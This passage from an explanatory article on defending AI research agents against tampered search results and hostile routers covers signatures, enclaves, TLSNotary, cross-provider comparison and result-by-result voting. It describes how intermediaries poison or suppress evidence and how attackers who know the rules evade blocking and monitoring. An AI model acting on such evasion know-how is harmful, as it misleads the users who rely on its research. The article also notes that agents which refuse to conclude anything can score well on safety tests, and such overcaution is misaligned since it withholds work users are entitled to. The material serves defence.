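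This reduced the attacker's success without affecting which product was chosen in runs without an attack, but only 21.2 percent of the attacked runs triggered a tag. When the researchers mentioned the invented measure on a second site, the defence had almost no effect, reducing the attacker's success rate from 18.8 to 17.5 percent. A publisher needs another website to do this. A search API could add the measure to two snippets under the addresses of well-known sites, and an append-only intermediary could attribute it to different sites in two successive responses.

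Other checks on sources have a similar weakness. Software that accepts information from established publishers will also accept a false score that a page-reading tool has placed under a crash-test laboratory's address. Checking citations confirms only that the answer matches the text the agent received, so an accurate quotation of altered text passes.

### Protecting messages between the agent and the model

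Cryptographic defences avoid having to judge whether text is plausible. Liu and colleagues, who tested the 428 routers, also tested three defences that a customer can use without the model provider's help. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* gives their results, which come from synthetic tests:

| Defence | Measured effect | Cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block commands that download from unlisted sites or install unlisted packages | Blocked all 1,000 malicious samples | Blocked 1.0% of harmless commands | An attacker who knew the rules got past it every time |
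| Flag tool calls that look unusual | Flagged 89.0% of plain attacks and about half of the disguised ones | Flagged 6.7% of harmless calls | Caught 43.5% of plain attacks when limited to 1% false alarms |
| Keep a log that nobody can rewrite | Prevents nothing, but helps to trace an attack afterwards | About 1.26 KB per entry | Someone has to examine it |

The blocking rule and the screening both inspect what the agent is about to do, so neither would detect a router that lowers a car seat's score in the search results. Fu and colleagues also point out that approved lists and reviews by another model assume that the response came unchanged from the provider.

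A digital signature would remove that assumption. The provider would sign each response with a private key, and the agent's software would use the matching public key to detect any change. Liu and colleagues propose signing the model's name, the tool call, the reason the model stopped and a one-time number that prevents someone from replaying an old response. They found no major provider that offered this.

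*Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes sign-c, a working signature scheme built on a widely used open-source router. Honest routers often reformat messages, so a signature over the whole message would reject legitimate traffic. Sign-c instead puts the fields that determine the agent's actions into a standard form and signs only those. If a router removes the signature, the software rejects the message. In tests, sign-c rejected every altered response and no honest ones, and it added 0.0167 percent to response time. The scheme is useful only if the model provider adopts it.

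Signing the tool calls in responses prevents a router from changing a research agent's search query on its way from the model to the software. If a scheme signs nothing else, the search results and the final answer remain exposed, because the software sends the results inside a request and the answer is prose. Sign-c also signs outgoing requests and can encrypt the message body. Encryption could protect the results and the answer from the router, but then a router such as OpenRouter couldn't read the model's query and run the search itself. Luo, Zhang and colleagues report on altered responses, so their results don't measure how well the scheme would protect search evidence.

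Xie and colleagues' defence needs no cooperation from the provider. It runs the router's message-handling code inside a hardware enclave, a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. Before sending anything, the customer's software checks that the enclave is running the expected code. This adds about six milliseconds per request. Customers must trust the processor's maker and the published code. The router's operator must also install the system, which a dishonest operator has little reason to do, although customers could refuse to use routers without it.

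None of these measures detects a search API that alters its results before sending them. The router would deliver the false results intact, and the signature would be valid.

### Proving where a page came from

An agent's software can protect a page by fetching it directly from the publisher and checking the site's certificate, so that neither the search API nor the page reader handles the text. A router between the software and the model can still alter the page afterwards, so direct fetching works best with a direct connection to the model provider.

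The main drawback of direct fetching is that many sites block automated visitors or require a browser to run code before any text appears, which is why customers pay for page readers. Direct fetching also depends on having the right address. A search API can send the agent to the attacker's own site, which will have a valid certificate for its own name. The agent also can't fetch a page whose address it never receives.

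If the operator has to use a page reader, it could ask for proof that the text came from the site. A saved TLS session isn't enough, because the reader has the same secret keys as the website and could use them to fabricate a convincing record. TLSNotary, an open-source protocol, splits the reader's copy of the keys between the reader and a separate verifier, which could be the agent's own software. The two have to work together throughout the session, so the reader can't forge a page alone. The session still looks like an ordinary visit to the website.

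This joint computation is much slower than a normal page visit, so it suits one decisive page better than every page an agent opens. A dishonest reader could still claim the page failed to load. An operator could treat a missing proof as suspicious, but honest readers fail often enough that this would cause many false alarms. Websites could make the joint computation unnecessary by signing their own pages, but each publisher would have to take part.

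### What a signature leaves open

**A signature shows who sent a result and that nobody has changed it since.** It doesn't show that the result is true, that the results were ranked honestly, or that the list is complete.

Signatures don't stop a search API from choosing results that favour one side. Suppose a parent asks about two car seats, and the API leaves out the crash-test laboratory's pages and returns ten genuine pages that favour one seat. The API could sign the response and each publisher could sign its page, and every signature would be valid. The attack by Xu and colleagues used only genuine documents and more than halved answer quality on one set of questions.

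A search company would have to commit to its index and ranking rules before seeing the query, then show that this index and these rules produced the list, to prove that the ranking was honest. Search companies keep their rules secret and update their indexes constantly, so they are unlikely to do this for web search. The method is more practical for a small collection of documents, where an operator can run the ranking again.

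Signed tool descriptions have a similar limit. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a system for tool servers that checks and signs each request before a tool runs. It also records the request in a log whose entries nobody can change unnoticed. The system can show that the agent called an approved search tool with a given query, but not that the tool did not manipulate its results.

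Signed search results would still be useful because they would expose changes made by a tool server or router. A customer who found a false snippet could also prove that the search company had sent it, which would make manipulation riskier for a company with a reputation to protect.

### Asking a second provider

A second search provider can reveal results that the first one left out, which no signature can do. But honest providers also return very different results, so it is hard to tell whether a disagreement is a sign of manipulation.

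Suppose an operator runs 100,000 research tasks through two providers. One provider alters its results in 100 tasks, and in 60 of these the two answers differ. If honest providers lead to different answers 20 percent of the time, the other 99,900 tasks produce 19,980 disagreements. The share of disagreements caused by an attack is

60 / (60 + 19,980) = 0.3 percent

The 20 percent is an assumption, but it isn't extreme for hard questions. In Selvam and Ghosh's experiment, one provider in an average pair led to a correct answer and the other to a wrong one on about 23 of 100 questions. The next table shows what happens if honest sources disagree less often and the comparison still catches 60 attacks.

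| How often honest sources differ | False alarms | Share of alarms caused by an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19,980 | 0.3% |
| 5% | 4,995 | 1.2% |
| 1% | 999 | 5.7% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 38% |

Comparison therefore works better on content that honest services should return identically. Even honest services will return different lists of results for "safest car seat", but two copies of the same laboratory page, fetched minutes apart, should show the same score. Luo and colleagues recommend fetching pages by several routes and checking that the copies agree. This can catch rewritten text but not suppression.

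Suppression is easier to detect across many queries. If one provider omits the laboratory's page from 40 of 50 car-seat searches while the other nearly always includes it, an operator has reason to investigate. The difference could still come from a legitimate ranking rule or a gap in the first provider's index.

Agreement between two search providers is reassuring only if they are independent. If each has an independent 1 percent chance of returning a particular false result, both will return it 0.01 percent of the time. If both buy their results from the same index, which their brand names may not reveal, both will return it 1 percent of the time. Two honest providers can also find the same false page on the web, and a hostile router can alter both sets of results before the model reads them.

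An operator who adds a provider shouldn't expect the model to identify who owns each source, since many of the models Chen and colleagues tested treated different types of source as independent evidence.

A second provider also adds fees and more text for the model to read, and another company sees the queries. If the agent merges the two lists, it may become more exposed, because if each provider independently has a 1 percent chance of being hostile, the chance that at least one is hostile is about 2 percent. The second provider helps most when the software keeps the lists separate and investigates important differences.

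### Treating each result separately

Isolate-then-aggregate methods try to limit the influence of any one result. The best-known example is RobustRAG, by Xiang and colleagues (2024). As Luo and colleagues describe it, the model answers from each search result alone, and the system then combines the answers so that a few bad results cannot overturn the final one. This guarantee holds as long as the number of corrupt results stays below a limit.

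A simple vote shows how such a guarantee works. Let h be the number of honest results that support the correct answer, r the number that support the most popular wrong answer, and c the number of controlled results. Results that don't address the question cast no vote. The correct answer wins if

h > r + c

If three honest results give a car seat's true score, no honest result gives a false one and the attacker adds one result, then 3 > 0 + 1 and the correct score wins, however persuasive the false page is. If a model reads all the results together, one page can include a claim that the others are mistaken, as the false article in the *Synthetic Web* experiment did. If the model answers from each page separately, that claim can't affect the answers from the other pages, and the false page gets only one vote.

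Controlling one result in every response makes the guarantee harder to meet. In the earlier example of eight searches, only three of the 80 honest results gave the disputed score, so the eight controlled results would outvote them if the system pooled all the votes. If the system votes after each search instead, each response needs at least two honest results with the correct score to outvote the controlled one, even when no honest result is wrong. If each response had an independent 90 percent chance of meeting this condition, all eight would meet it only 43 percent of the time.

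The guarantee also covers only a fixed set of results, but a search agent's next query depends on what it has read. A controlled result can lose the vote on the crash-test score and still introduce a term that the agent looks up. In the test by Ye and colleagues, a search for the invented product's name returned only the attacker's pages, which would leave no honest votes. The system could ignore any lead that appears in only one result, but useful discoveries often start with such a lead. Some questions also need facts from two pages, neither of which is enough by itself.

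Eight searches with ten results each would need about 80 separate model answers before the system combined them. The method is a reasonable choice for a short factual question with several relevant honest sources. It offers little protection against a search API that can remove or replace results, because the API can corrupt more passages than the method tolerates.

### What an operator can do now

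The best-supported measure is to limit what an agent may do on search evidence alone. For example, an agent can compare car seats without being able to order one. According to Luo and colleagues, systems that fix an agent's permitted steps before it reads untrusted text can protect actions such as sending messages or changing files. They can't protect the research itself, because a research agent has to change its plan in response to what it reads.

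Human approval helps only if the person has better evidence than the agent. A parent who approves a purchase after reading the agent's summary may be relying on the same false score. For a consequential decision, the software should directly fetch the page the decision depends on and show the person the relevant passage. Usually only one or two pages need this check, not everything the agent saw. If direct fetching fails, a second page reader is a reasonable substitute. If both fail, the agent should say that it could not confirm the claim.

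Operators should also remove intermediaries they don't need, for example by connecting directly to the model provider and using its built-in search tool. If a router is necessary, *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* recommends choosing one for a reason outside the marketplace, such as a known team or an enforceable contract. Self-hosting a router removes the outside operator but adds maintenance. For example, in August 2026, LiteLLM's developers disclosed a flaw that let any authenticated user make the router send its provider keys to a destination the user chose. They had already released fixes.

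Extra searches helped in Dong and colleagues' experiment because honest results followed the false page. An operator should therefore send some of the extra searches through a service with a separate index.

The choice of model and settings also matters. In the hierarchical poisoning study, turning on explicit reasoning reduced the endorsement rate under the cautionary prompt from 30.1 to 21.3 percent for Kimi-K3 and from 43.3 to 23.5 percent for Qwen3.8-27B. Operators should test the whole agent on their own kinds of question. They should include questions with no attack, because an agent that refuses to conclude anything can also score well on safety.

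Finally, operators should log each raw response before any router can alter it, and store the log where no intermediary can reach it. They can then recheck a random sample of real queries from a different account, which is better than sending obvious test queries that an attacker may recognise. For each query, they can fetch the decisive pages again and look for relevant pages that the original response omitted. They should do this soon after the task, while a changed score is still more likely to mean tampering than an ordinary page update.
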